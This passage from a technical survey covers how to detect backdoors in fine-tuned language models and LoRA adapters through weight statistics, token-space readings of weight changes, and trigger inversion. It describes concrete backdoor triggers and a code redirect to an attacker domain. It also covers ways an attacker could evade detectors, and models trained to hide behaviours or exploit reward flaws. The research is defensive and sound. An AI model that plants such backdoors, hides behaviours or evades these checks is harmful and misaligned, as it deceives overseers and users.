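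This was a fairly easy test. The new poisoned adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as those in the calibration set. The new clean ones came from four of the eight datasets used in calibration, and none were code or classification adapters, although the paper's abstract lists both. The calibration set did at least include classification adapters, but the final test didn't measure false alarms on them. The adapters also changed only one layer, the 21st, whereas adapters commonly change many. Finding no false alarms among 50 clean adapters is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 6%.

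The classifier in *PEFTGuard* receives every entry of Δ*W* for the query and value matrices in all layers, rather than 20 summary numbers. For Llama-2-7B, that is 64 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, or about a billion numbers, which a convolutional layer reduces before the final classification. The paper also introduces a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. Both kinds come from the same tasks, including the classification of news and film reviews, so the classifier can't separate them just by recognizing a narrow task.

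The classifier had an AUC of 1.00 on all seven base models in the main comparison, and its accuracy was between 98% and 100%. It needed few training examples for the size of its input. In one experiment, 100 training adapters gave 97% accuracy and 200 gave 100%. On the same language-generation task, the query-based method MNTD of Xu and colleagues was right only 51% of the time.

Transfer to new attacks was much worse. A classifier trained on adapters whose trigger was a rare word was only 50% accurate on three other attacks, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.72. Accuracy on a fourth attack rose to between 90% and 95% after training on the other three together, adding a loss that pulls adapters of the same kind closer, and averaging several classifiers. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test transfer to new attacks, so it is unclear whether a 20-number summary would generalize better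 or worse.

### Results at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

Perfect scores on small models may not carry over to larger ones. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 to recognize prompt injections, texts that try to hijack a language model. A backdoor made the adapter label an attack as harmless if the prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the backdoor work every time.

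The best of 19 weight statistics was the standard deviation of the update's size across the adapter's 196 matrices, with each size adjusted for the matrix's dimensions. It separated 4 clean adapters from 30 poisoned ones perfectly, but the lowest poisoned value was only about 1% above the highest clean one. On the 7-billion-parameter version, with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.65, and none of the 19 statistics exceeded 0.70.

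Lelle traced the fall to the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data, among other things. At 1.5 billion parameters, poisoning raised the statistic by about four times its normal variation between clean adapters. At 7 billion, the rise was a quarter of that variation. Even adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had the same average value as the clean ones, although their backdoors worked 96% of the time.

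Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites this fall as evidence that detecting backdoors from weights gets harder with scale. This is weak evidence for such a general claim. With only 4 clean adapters, an AUC of 0.65 is within one standard error of chance, but it is also compatible with a fairly good detector. The 19 poisoned adapters included some trained with only 3 or 5 poisoned examples, where the backdoor usually failed. *PEFTGuard* had an AUC of 1.00 on Llama-2-13B, a model almost twice as large. More plausibly, a classifier trained on hundreds of adapters can still detect a backdoor in a larger model when a single summary number no longer reveals it.

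The best-performing statistic also isn't a measure of concentration. Several measures of concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64 even on the smaller model, so Lelle regards the hypothesis of a dominant singular direction as "decisively rejected". The results for spectral entropy are less clear-cut. The table compares the AUCs of spectral entropy and the overall size of the update, each used alone. The figures for the 2B and 3B models come from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, and the other two from Lelle.

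| Base model | Size of the update | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Entropy was moderately informative on all four of the smaller models, which is consistent with the argument about shared triggers. The size of the update was a strong sign of poisoning in only one. This may be because the clean adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues came from eight datasets, which probably changed the weights by very different amounts. Lelle's clean and poisoned adapters had the same task and training settings, so poisoning was the only systematic difference between them. If the variety of datasets explains the weaker result, size would also be a poor guide in a public collection.

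Even a strong statistic needs calibration for each kind of adapter. Lelle's threshold for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. The rank is in the adapter's configuration file, so an analyst can correct for it. On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation that had worked well on Qwen reached an AUC of only 0.56, while the average size reached 1.00. That test had only three backdoored and three clean adapters, and a feature unrelated to backdoors would separate them perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten.

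### Traces of how the adapter was trained

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) shows that a spectral detector can easily pick up something other than harm. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, some healthy and others meant to make the model worse, but none with backdoors. Most of the bad ones were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers. Paul reversed the preferences, so that the model learned to favor harmful answers in one group of adapters and unhelpful answers in another.

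A classifier given the adapters' norms, spectral measures and singular vectors separated healthy from bad adapters perfectly. However, the healthy adapters all came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and the bad ones from DPO, so the classifier could have succeeded by recognizing DPO. It also flagged both DPO groups equally well, although only one had become much more dangerous. Models trained to favor harmful answers complied with 27% of harmful requests, compared with 15% for those trained to be unhelpful and 11% for the healthy ones.

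The spectra did contain some information about the training data. The two DPO groups differed only in which preferences were reversed, and Paul could tell them apart with an AUC of 1.00, though the test set had only five adapters.

Paul built a third group of bad adapters without gradient descent, by writing a chosen direction directly into the LoRA matrices. These changes were close to rank 1, the most concentrated spectrum possible, and they left the model unable to produce coherent text. Yet a classifier trained on the DPO adapters gave every adapter in this group a lower risk score than any DPO adapter.

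*PEFTGuard* had a similar failure. Its classifier, trained on ordinary LoRA adapters, had an AUC of 0.00 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. An AUC of zero means that every backdoored adapter scored below every clean one, so the classifier had detected a real difference but ranked the two groups in the wrong order. Analysts can't control how people train the adapters they upload to a public collection. Such a detector would therefore need clean and poisoned examples for each base model and each common training method, and its scores for adapters made in an unfamiliar way could be misleading.

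## Reading a fine-tune's weight changes as words

A spectral detector can give an adapter a suspicious score, but the score doesn't show what the adapter makes the model do. An analyst can learn more from a language model because it has a fixed vocabulary that people can read. The analyst can calculate which tokens a weight change affects most and read the resulting list. Two studies from November 2026 use such lists to find backdoors, one by searching for the trigger and the other by searching for its effects.

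### Scoring a direction against every token

For each position in a text, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this list and adds its own output to it. After the last layer, the model compares the list with its output matrix *E*, which has one row per token. Apart from a normalization step, the score of token *k* as the next token is

*e*<sub>*k*</sub> · *u*,

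where *e*<sub>*k*</sub> is the token's row and *u* is the residual stream.

The formula also works for any vector that a layer might add to the stream. Suppose the stream has only two entries, and the rows for "test", "invalid" and "the" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The vector (0.5, 2) gives them scores of 0.5, 2 and −1.9, so adding it to the stream mainly makes "invalid" more likely. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist popularized this way of reading a model's middle layers in 2020, under the name *logit lens*.

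*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to all the main weight matrices of a language model. Some of these matrices write to the residual stream. When a neuron is active, the model adds that neuron's column of the matrix to the stream, and the column's top-scoring tokens are the ones the neuron promotes. Other matrices read from the stream. Each row *r* of such a matrix is a detector whose response to the stream *h* is *r* · *h*.

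Translating a detector into words takes one more step. If *F* is a matrix with *FE* = *I*, then

*r* · *h* = (*F*<sup>T</sup>*r*) · (*Eh*),

so *F*<sup>T</sup>*r* describes the detector in terms of token scores. The standard choice for *F* is the pseudo-inverse of *E*. But a person will read only the top few dozen of 50,000 tokens, and with the pseudo-inverse those few represent the detector poorly. Dar and colleagues therefore use *E*<sup>T</sup> in place of *F*. The description becomes *Er*, which is the same calculation as for a matrix that writes.

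A token, unlike a position in a weight matrix, means the same thing in every model that uses the same tokenizer. Dar and colleagues compared BERT language models trained from different random starting weights. After they translated the weights into token scores, layers of one model tended to match the same layers of the other. Without the translation, the matching looked random. Tokens are thus a little like the named functions a code analyzer relies on, although no documentation describes what a network should do with them.

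The method also works on the difference between two models. Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the last three layers of a small GPT-2 model to tell favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones, then translated the weight changes into lists of words. Many of the lists contained words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". These words appeared in the matrices that read from the stream but not in those that write to it, which Dar and colleagues found curious. A likely reason is that the model only had to choose between two labels, so it needed to recognize opinions but not write them.

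A text-generating model with a backdoor must recognize the trigger and then write something different, so its weight changes may contain traces of the trigger on the reading side and of its effect on the writing side.

### Recovering a word of the trigger

Khilar searches the reading side. The test models answer questions about capital cities and learn to give the correct answer even when the question suggests a wrong one, such as Quito for Peru. A backdoored model agrees with the wrong suggestion if the prompt starts with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:".

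To notice the trigger, some early layers must react to its tokens differently than before. Khilar measures how strongly the fine-tune changed a layer's reaction to each token *k* in the vocabulary, and calls this the token's *salience*:

σ<sub>*l*</sub>(*k*) = average over matrices *M* of ‖Δ*W*<sub>*M*</sub> *x*<sub>*l*</sub>(*k*)‖

Here *x*<sub>*l*</sub>(*k*) is the vector that layer *l* receives for token *k*, and Δ*W*<sub>*M*</sub> is matrix *M* in the suspect model minus the same matrix in a clean reference model. The average covers either the input matrices of the layer's attention part or those of its *MLP*, the block of ordinary neurons that follows attention.

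At the first layer, *x*<sub>*l*</sub>(*k*) is close to the token's embedding, but each layer alters it further. Khilar therefore runs the trusted base model on every token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the vectors that reach each layer. On 12 backdoored models, some with frozen early layers, these averages led to the right word every time, while plain embeddings led to it in 8.

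Ranking tokens by salience alone is unreliable, because every fine-tune of a base model tends to amplify the same directions. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave salience values with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar corrects for this with at least five other clean fine-tunes. Each pair of them gives a difference that contains no backdoor, and the salience of a token across all pairs has a mean μ(*k*) and a standard deviation *s*(*k*). The final score is

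*z*<sub>*l*</sub>(*k*) = (σ<sub>*l*</sub>(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*).

If a common token has a salience of 9.0 in the suspect, and the clean pairs average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its score is only 0.4. If "ledger" has a salience of 3.0, and the clean pairs average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, its score is 8. The method calculates these scores at ten places in the early layers and keeps each token's highest. It then discards punctuation, numbers and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns the highest-scoring remaining token.

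The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. The method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. An analyst with this word can try likely completions and confirm the backdoor.

Khilar fixed the rule before the main test and counted a result as correct only if the single returned token belonged to the trigger. The result was correct for all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. These models cover only six triggers, since Khilar trained several models for each one. The results were also correct for all six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar does not count them because those models had learned the question-answering task poorly.

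The standardization seems to matter more for some base models than for others. Khilar calls it the most important step, and in one comparison the method found all three triggers with it and none without it. In earlier development tests, though, unstandardized salience against one clean fine-tune found 11 of 12 backdoors on SmolLM2-360M but none of three on GPT-2-medium.

Some of the signal comes from the presence of an unusual phrase in the training data. The fine-tuning data included decoys, similar phrases paired with honest answers. Two of them, "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:", share a word with the trigger, so "ledger" appeared more often than a word from only one decoy. In a control with an earlier trigger, "Zenith protocol:", the word "protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models. It ranked 107th in a twin trained on the same phrase with honest answers, so the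 phrase's frequency doesn't explain the whole result. But it ranked 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune, so a company that trains its model on a harmless fixed phrase could leave a weaker version of the same trace.

### A trace that is not the mechanism

Unlike Clang's warning about an open file, Khilar's result doesn't show where to make a repair. Restoring every scanned weight to its value in the base model left the attack success rate at 97%. Further tests indicated that the backdoor is spread redundantly over roughly the first eight layers, so no group of four layers is essential. The statistic detects a mark that usually accompanies the backdoor but can outlast it. The method still returned a token of the trigger for a Qwen model that had lost its backdoor during additional clean training.

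The recovered word is still useful. Deleting it from prompts lowered the average attack success rate for six triggers from 100% to 5%, without any change to the model. An extra round of fine-tuning on clean data left the rate at 99%.

The method has been shown to work only in a narrow setting. None of the main test models had more than 500 million parameters, and they all did the same artificial task. An attacker can suppress the statistic by training against it. The method would also miss a trigger made of digits, because its last step discards digits.

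### A one-page summary of the change

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, searches the writing side for the backdoor's effect. The test models are versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. If a prompt asks a backdoored model to contact `billing.northwind.test` and includes a phrase such as "the Beech trial", the model writes code that contacts `billing.northwind.invalid` instead. In a real product, such a redirect could send a customer's data to the attacker.

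A script summarizes the difference between the base model and the fine-tune in two tables of 40 rows each. For the first table, the script uses the singular value decomposition of the weight change Δ*W* to find the 16 strongest output directions for each matrix that writes to the residual stream, then finds the tokens that align best with them. It also includes the changes to the individual neurons that changed most. It then ranks tokens higher if they are rare in ordinary answers and absent from the same lists for 30 clean fine-tunes. In one backdoored model, "invalid" came first, with a high score in 20 directions.

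This table leaves out most of the change. In three fine-tunes that Bulut examined, the top 16 directions typically accounted for 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to an MLP's output matrix. The directions also have no sign, so a reader can't tell from a high score whether the fine-tune made a token more or less likely.

The second table covers a single component in full, the MLP of the last layer. No later layer can alter its output before the model scores the vocabulary. Bulut took 115 tokens from the correct answers to six example tasks. For each token *a*, the script feeds the token's embedding into this MLP with the old and the new weights, and subtracts the results:

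*d*<sub>*a*</sub> = MLP<sub>suspect</sub>(*e*<sub>*a*</sub>) − MLP<sub>base</sub>(*e*<sub>*a*</sub>)

Apart from a rescaling step, the score of token *k* then changes by *e*<sub>*k*</sub> · *d*<sub>*a*</sub>. The table lists the five tokens whose scores rise most. These are parts of three rows from a backdoored model, with scores in standard deviations above the average token.

| Where the model is at | Tokens that the fine-tune raises most | Clean fine-tunes that also raise the first one |
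|---|---|---|
| `test` | "invalid" 9.0, " invalid" 6.8, " Invalid" 6.6 | 0 of 22 |
| `,` | " <=" 5.5, "<=" 5.1, "++)" 5.1 | 0 of 22 |
| `Session` | " invalid" 5.3, " corresponding" 5.2, " return" 4.6 | 0 of 22 |

The first row shows the backdoor. Every address in the example tasks ends in `test`, and where the model is about to write that word, the fine-tune pushes it toward "invalid". The second row is noise, as most rows are. Neither the last column nor the size of the scores distinguishes the two, since clean fine-tunes can have rows that are just as unusual. To tell them apart, a reader has to understand that replacing the end of a web address matters and that promoting "<=" after a comma probably doesn't.

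Bulut gave this task to GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI. It received the summary, the six example tasks and a *brief*, a few sentences describing what the customer had ordered. It had no tools or access to the weights. For each fine-tune, it listed up to three findings and estimated the probability of a security-relevant change outside the brief. A probability above 50% counted as a flag.

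The method flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, and in all 40 its first finding correctly described the redirect. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, a false positive rate of 2.2%. It missed more backdoored models at lower poisoning rates, flagging 15 of 16 when the rate was 22% but only 11 of 16 when it was 4%.

GPT-6 Astra's verdicts depended on the rows that revealed the redirect. It flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut removed those rows, but flagged 41 when Bulut instead removed the same number of other rows.

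### What the brief adds

A company moving its servers to new addresses might order a fine-tune that changes `test` to `invalid`, so this change is not always an attack. The weights can show that the model now writes different addresses, but not whether the customer asked for that. Spectral detectors have the same difficulty with narrow, harmless adapters.

The brief describes what the fine-tune was meant to change. Bulut's standard brief asked for better code for web requests and ruled out any change to where the requests go. A second brief allowed a move to addresses ending in `invalid`, and under it GPT-6 Astra flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored models. A third allowed a move to some other ending, such as `example`, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 42 because the models still used `invalid`, which that brief did not allow. It gave the right verdict under all three briefs for 39 of the models.

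Code analyzers need less help of this kind, because they can look for errors like leaving a file open, which is a mistake in almost any program. Bulut's method is closer to code review than to a lint rule. In code review, programmers compare an edit with its description to check things that depend on the program's purpose, such as whether it contacts the right server.

An earlier pilot by Bulut suggests that the comparison with a brief helps. In the pilot, a large language model could analyze the weights with its own code but had no brief. It picked out the backdoored fine-tune in all 17 pairs of backdoored and clean models, but flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models when it judged them one at a time. It had often found the changed output but did not classify it as a backdoor without a trigger. The later study also changed the format of the evidence, so the brief may account for only part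 of the improvement.

The brief also made the test easier. It ruled out changes to where requests go, which was the one thing that had changed, and the instructions to GPT-6 Astra gave a request's destination as an example of something security-relevant. If a customer had written only "make the model better at coding", the brief would have directed less attention to that change.

The method was weaker on backdoors that Bulut had not designed the summary for. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 redirects to another new ending, but only 6 of 15 backdoors that added a second request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. Another language model proposed two further kinds of harmful change, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 2 of the 16 models that learned them.

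### A short script and a cheap test

A simple script did nearly as well as GPT-6 Astra on the same summaries. It looks for a row at a piece of a web address where the fine-tune strongly raises a word that isn't in the example answers. It also caught 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Bulut averaged the accuracy on cases that should be flagged and the accuracy on cases that should not, over all the main tests, including those with other briefs. On this measure, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.8% and the script 88.8%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

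Most of the detection therefore happens when the summary is calculated. The script is a lint rule for one kind of backdoor, and Bulut could write it because that backdoor was already known. A language model is more flexible, since it can follow instructions in plain English and needs no tuned threshold. In a small trial on Gemma 3 1B, GPT-6 Astra used the same instructions as before and flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones. The script, with its old threshold, flagged 17 of the clean models. But an even simpler rule, based only on how unusual the top row was, also made no mistakes.

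A second comparison is less favorable to weight reading. Bulut ran the base model and the fine-tune on the six example tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that were at least twice as likely in the fine-tune. This takes only twelve passes through the models. GPT-6 Astra then reviewed these lists in the same way as the weight summaries.

| Models | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the outputs |
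|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes, matched to them | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The difference on full fine-tunes could be chance (*p* = 0.07), but the difference on adapters could not. The usual argument for reading weights is that tests miss a backdoor unless they contain the trigger. Here the redirect also affected prompts without the trigger, making "invalid" somewhat more likely even where the model still wrote the correct address. Litmus patterns may work for a similar reason. An attacker who prevented this effect would make the output test less useful and might also weaken the trace in the weights, but Bulut didn't test such an attacker.

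The method failed on LoRA adapters because Bulut's adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the last layer's MLP was the same as in the base model and the second table was empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for just 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters, and GPT-6 Astra flagged none of them. This failure is specific to one summary, and other methods might still work on such adapters. Bulut mentions a new scanner by Onofri, Urian and Bar Or of the security company CrowdStrike that translates each of an adapter's write directions into tokens, then runs the suspicious models to search for a trigger.

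### How static the two methods are

Khilar runs the base model on the whole vocabulary but never runs the suspect model, whose weights are used only in matrix multiplication. Combining five openings with 49,152 tokens gives about 246,000 short inputs. Running them takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the analyst can reuse the results for every fine-tune of the same base.

Bulut's script runs no text through either model, but it does run the suspect model's last MLP, including its nonlinear function, on 115 embeddings. This is like calling one function with chosen arguments without running the rest of the program. Only the first table is fully static, since it needs only matrices, and it was the less informative of the two.

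These differences matter little for safety, because a network's weights can only produce numbers, and running a model in isolation does no harm if nobody acts on its output. The more important advantage is that neither method requires the analyst to guess the trigger. Both require a trusted base model and a set of clean fine-tunes, which the analyst may have to train.

### Models that describe a fine-tune

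Goel and colleagues built an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own training, and tested it on models with hidden topics. They trained each model to bring up a particular topic only after a secret three-digit code. They made 4,760 of these fine-tunes for each base model and kept 100 for testing. On Qwen3-4B, descriptions of the topic scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

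The same approach failed to name the trigger. Adapters trained to report the three-digit code got 0 of 100 right on every model tested. Goel and colleagues suggest that a network can contain a test for a code without containing the code in a readable form, just as a program can check a password against a scrambled copy. Khilar's success with "ledger" doesn't contradict this, because words like "ledger" are tokens that the fine-tune has to treat specially, and Khilar's method discards digits anyway.

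Goel and colleagues' adapters also did not transfer. One trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 when it had to summarize news stories that a model had learned. Shenoy and colleagues obtained much broader transfer with a 70-billion-parameter model and more varied training behaviors. They tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors that had also learned not to confess them. An AI investigator had ten guesses per model and succeeded if any of them was correct. It identified the behavior 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. On a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 learned habits but never the goal behind them.

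Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, measured how much it helps to run the suspect model. They tried to recover an *agent skill*, a document of instructions for some kind of task, from the adapter that stores it. The weight changes of different adapters were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88. As in Khilar's experiments, what all fine-tunes share can hide what is specific to one. After the researchers subtracted the common part, 73% of an adapter's 40 highest-scoring words appeared in its own document, compared with 11% in other documents. Without the subtraction, the figures were 40% and 8%.

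A list of words is still far from a set of instructions. Among writers that used those words and similar instructions from other documents, without running the adapter, the best recovered about 22% of the key instructions. Another method, trained to translate the adapter's weights directly, scored about the same with the wrong adapter as with the right one. Running the adapter raised recovery to 39% to 44%, compared with less than 2% for a wrong adapter. This worked well only for adapters made from the document itself. When an adapter had learned only from answers that followed the instructions, the trained writers recovered 1% to 2%.

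It is less clear what a language model can do with raw weights and no prepared summary. Bulut cites an experiment by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues in which a leading model received the weights of two fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M and had to pick the one that flatters users. It failed all four attempts but succeeded when given attention patterns from running the models.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to read weights. The model receives each row of a small network's matrices as if it were a token, followed by a question such as whether the network has dead neurons. The training networks had ten kinds of harmless fault and no backdoors. In the test, they scored each network by adding up the model's suspicious answers to 13 questions. The AUC was 0.93 on a standard backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four attacks,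 including two meant to leave a fainter trace. In a comparison with a hand-made statistic, the model did slightly worse on the attack the statistic suited (0.89 against 0.93) but better on another (0.77 against 0.45).

Unlike most other methods in this area, this reader needs neither a base model nor examples of backdoors. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cautions that a specially trained reader's success is not evidence that a general-purpose model can do the same. The networks also had only about 2,000 parameters each. At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the reader wrongly flagged 20% of the clean networks.

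## False alarms, larger models and attackers who know the detector

Before adopting a code analyzer, a company usually runs it on its own programs and counts the real bugs and false warnings. Most detectors for neural networks have been tested under easier conditions, on suspect models with the same maker, task and training settings as the models the detector learned from. In a public collection, the models come from many people, nearly all the models are probably clean, and an attacker may have read the papers on detection.

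### Detectors outside their own round

Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's test team ran detectors from three image classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three, to check how well they worked on unfamiliar models. The December detectors from a team at Arm and UC San Diego did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets. SRI's February detectors also did well only on the February models.

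A team from Purdue and Rutgers improved over time. Its August detectors carried over slightly to the December models and poorly to the February ones. By February, some of its detectors also did well on the August models and passably on the December ones. But the team had seen both earlier rounds by then, so this is weak evidence about how its detectors would do on a new kind of model. Several of these teams used trigger inversion, so the problem is not limited to methods that read weights.

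Detectors could also overfit within a round. Three of the Purdue and Rutgers team's early entries in February did very well on the published training models and poorly on the hidden test models. The next entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and was the first to reach the round's target. The test team found no sign that competitors were learning the hidden models' labels by entering repeatedly, because scores on a second hidden set were about as good.

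Reese and colleagues looked for the properties of a model that make detectors fail, partly by fitting a decision tree to each detector's results using the roughly 50 settings recorded for every model in each round. They conclude that many detectors cope well with changes in architecture and source dataset but are extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of training epochs, the model's accuracy and the type of trigger. This is awkward for an analyst with a downloaded model, who can read the architecture from the file but often has no record of the learning rate.

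A clean model can look suspicious if its training settings differ from those of the reference models. Khilar tested six clean fine-tunes that differed in this way, and the method flagged two of them. Rescaling each model's weight difference to a typical overall size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoor it had caught before. However, a detector that flags none of six clean models could still have a false positive rate of up to 39%.

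### Larger models

The ICSI team kept the dataset and the type of trigger fixed and found that its weight statistics became less accurate as the models grew. The team attributes this to the spare capacity of large networks. Learning a backdoor requires large changes to some weights in a small network, while in a large one many slight changes can add up to an equally strong response.

In the earlier example, a backdoor shifted 1,000 weights by a tenth of their normal variation, and a detector that combined the shifts reached an AUC of 0.99. If the same total effect is spread over 100,000 weights in a larger network, each weight needs to shift by only a thousandth of its normal variation. The combined signal is then 0.001 × √100,000 ≈ 0.32 times the normal variation, a tenth of what it was, and the AUC falls to 0.59. However, weights in wider layers are usually smaller and vary less, which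 could cancel much of this loss.

According to Reese and colleagues, how easily a backdoor can be detected depends on the network's capacity relative to its task. A network that needs nearly all its weights for a difficult task has little spare capacity, so a backdoor should stand out. An oversized network with a simple task has many weights that hardly matter, and a backdoor can blend in with them. If this is right, parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a model is to check.

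They also warn that other factors may explain part of the decline. A larger model gives the detector more features, so the detector needs more example models to avoid overfitting. Architectures differ too, and backdoors may be easier to see in a ResNet than in a VGG network of similar size. The mixed results of *PEFTGuard* and Lelle on larger models don't settle the question either.

TrojAI did not test detectors on frontier models, which Reese and colleagues describe as models with more than about 7 billion parameters. Many models that people now download are far larger than that.

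### Natural trojans

Some false alarms may point to real weaknesses that nobody planted. An image classifier whose training photographs of cows nearly always show grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a classifier of aerial photographs learns that soccer fields usually belong to schools. It might then label a military base with a soccer field as a school, and an army that knew this could build a soccer field on its base to cause the mistake. Such a weakness is a *natural trojan*, though the test team preferred "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" suggests intent.

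The team first took each competitor's best detector in a round and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors misclassified. Over the first 12 rounds, it listed 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The team then drew thousands of random groups of clean models from each round and checked whether the listed models' settings differed from those of the random groups.

The listed models had generally received stronger *adversarial training*, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. In one round of text classifiers, half of the 36 listed models were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings caused no false alarms.

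In a second experiment, the team used an optimizer to look for small patches that would make each of the traffic-sign models from round 11 misread a sign. Excluding cases where the optimizer had found a planted trigger, the patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. None of the remaining patches that resembled TrojAI's triggers in size and position worked on more than 80% of images, whereas the planted triggers nearly always worked. A plain black patch sometimes worked, but much less often than an optimized one.

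Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities are real but weaker than planted backdoors, and that they did not seem to distort the program's scores. Yet they also write, in their lessons learned, that such vulnerabilities often led to false positives. The patch experiment can't resolve this conflict, because only one of round 11's 108 clean models had misled at least half of the detectors. A better test would be to look for patches in the rounds with many false alarms and check whether the models that caused them are easier to fool.

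Ex-Ray, a tool from the program, tries to separate the two kinds of weakness. When a scanner finds a patch that makes the network classify images of class A as class B, Ex-Ray compares the features the patch changes with those that normally distinguish A from B. If two people differ only in their noses, a patch that makes the network mistake one for the other by changing the nose is natural. A yellow square that makes the network read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign is not natural, because speed-limit signs have no yellow squares. Adding Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of one scanner by 17–41% and of another by 25%.

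### Most flags in a public collection would be wrong

In Bulut's main test, the language model that read weight summaries caught 85% of backdoored models and flagged 2.2% of clean ones. Suppose someone used a detector with these rates on a collection of 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. (Nobody knows the true share.)

| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 85 |
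| Clean | 99,900 | 2,198 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,283 |

Only 85 of the 2,283 flags would be right, or 3.7%. The general formula, for a share π of backdoored models, a detection rate *d* and a false positive rate *f*, is

share of flags that are right = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

Catching more backdoors would hardly help. Even if the detector caught every one, only 4.4% of its flags would be right. For half of its flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.085%, or about one clean model in 1,200. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, an evaluator would need to test about 3,500 clean models without a single false alarm. Bulut's test of 320 clean models is large by the standards of this research, but its result is compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from 0.9% to 4.5%, which means that between about 2% and 9% of flags would be right.

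A similarly large share of code analyzers' warnings can be false. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 433 warnings from the analyzer that the Chinese company Tencent uses on its advertising software. The warnings were of the three most common types, including possible division by zero, and reviewers found that 328 of them (76%) were false. The paper also cites studies of two well-known analyzers, CodeQL and Infer, in which over 95% of null-pointer warnings in large projects such as the Linux kernel were false.

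False positives are a main reason programmers ignore or abandon analyzers, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models use analyzers' warnings. A programmer at Tencent can settle a warning in 10 to 20 minutes by reading the code around the line it points to. At that speed, someone could review all 2,283 flags in 380 to 760 hours. But most weight classifiers return only a score, so the reviewer would have no equivalent code to read. Bulut's method is more useful for review because it describes the suspected change, which an analyst can look for in the model's output.

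Software can also review warnings about code. Du and colleagues found that combining language models with further static analysis removed 94–98% of the false warnings and kept most of the real ones, for at most 12 cents per warning. Their tool checks whether the program can follow the path in the warning.

There is little evidence on false alarms in real collections of models. Bulut cites a study in which two language models audited 103 public models that the researchers had not altered. The auditors could read the weights and run the models. The first flagged two models. The second flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102, so it raised few false alarms because it almost never reached a conclusion.

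### Trigger inversion

An analyst can get better evidence by searching for the trigger. In the usual form of trigger inversion for images, the analyst picks a possible target class *c* and collects some clean images *x*. An optimizer then looks for a mask *m* and a pattern *t* that minimize

Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *L*(*f*((1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *t*), *c*) + λ|*m*|.

The first part is small when the model *f* assigns the altered images to class *c*, and the second keeps the altered area small. The optimizer starts from random values and adjusts them step by step. The analyst runs the search for every class and compares the results. For example, making the model classify any sign as a yield sign might take a patch that covers half the image, while a square of a few pixels is enough for "speed limit". The speed-limit class is then the likely target of a backdoor.

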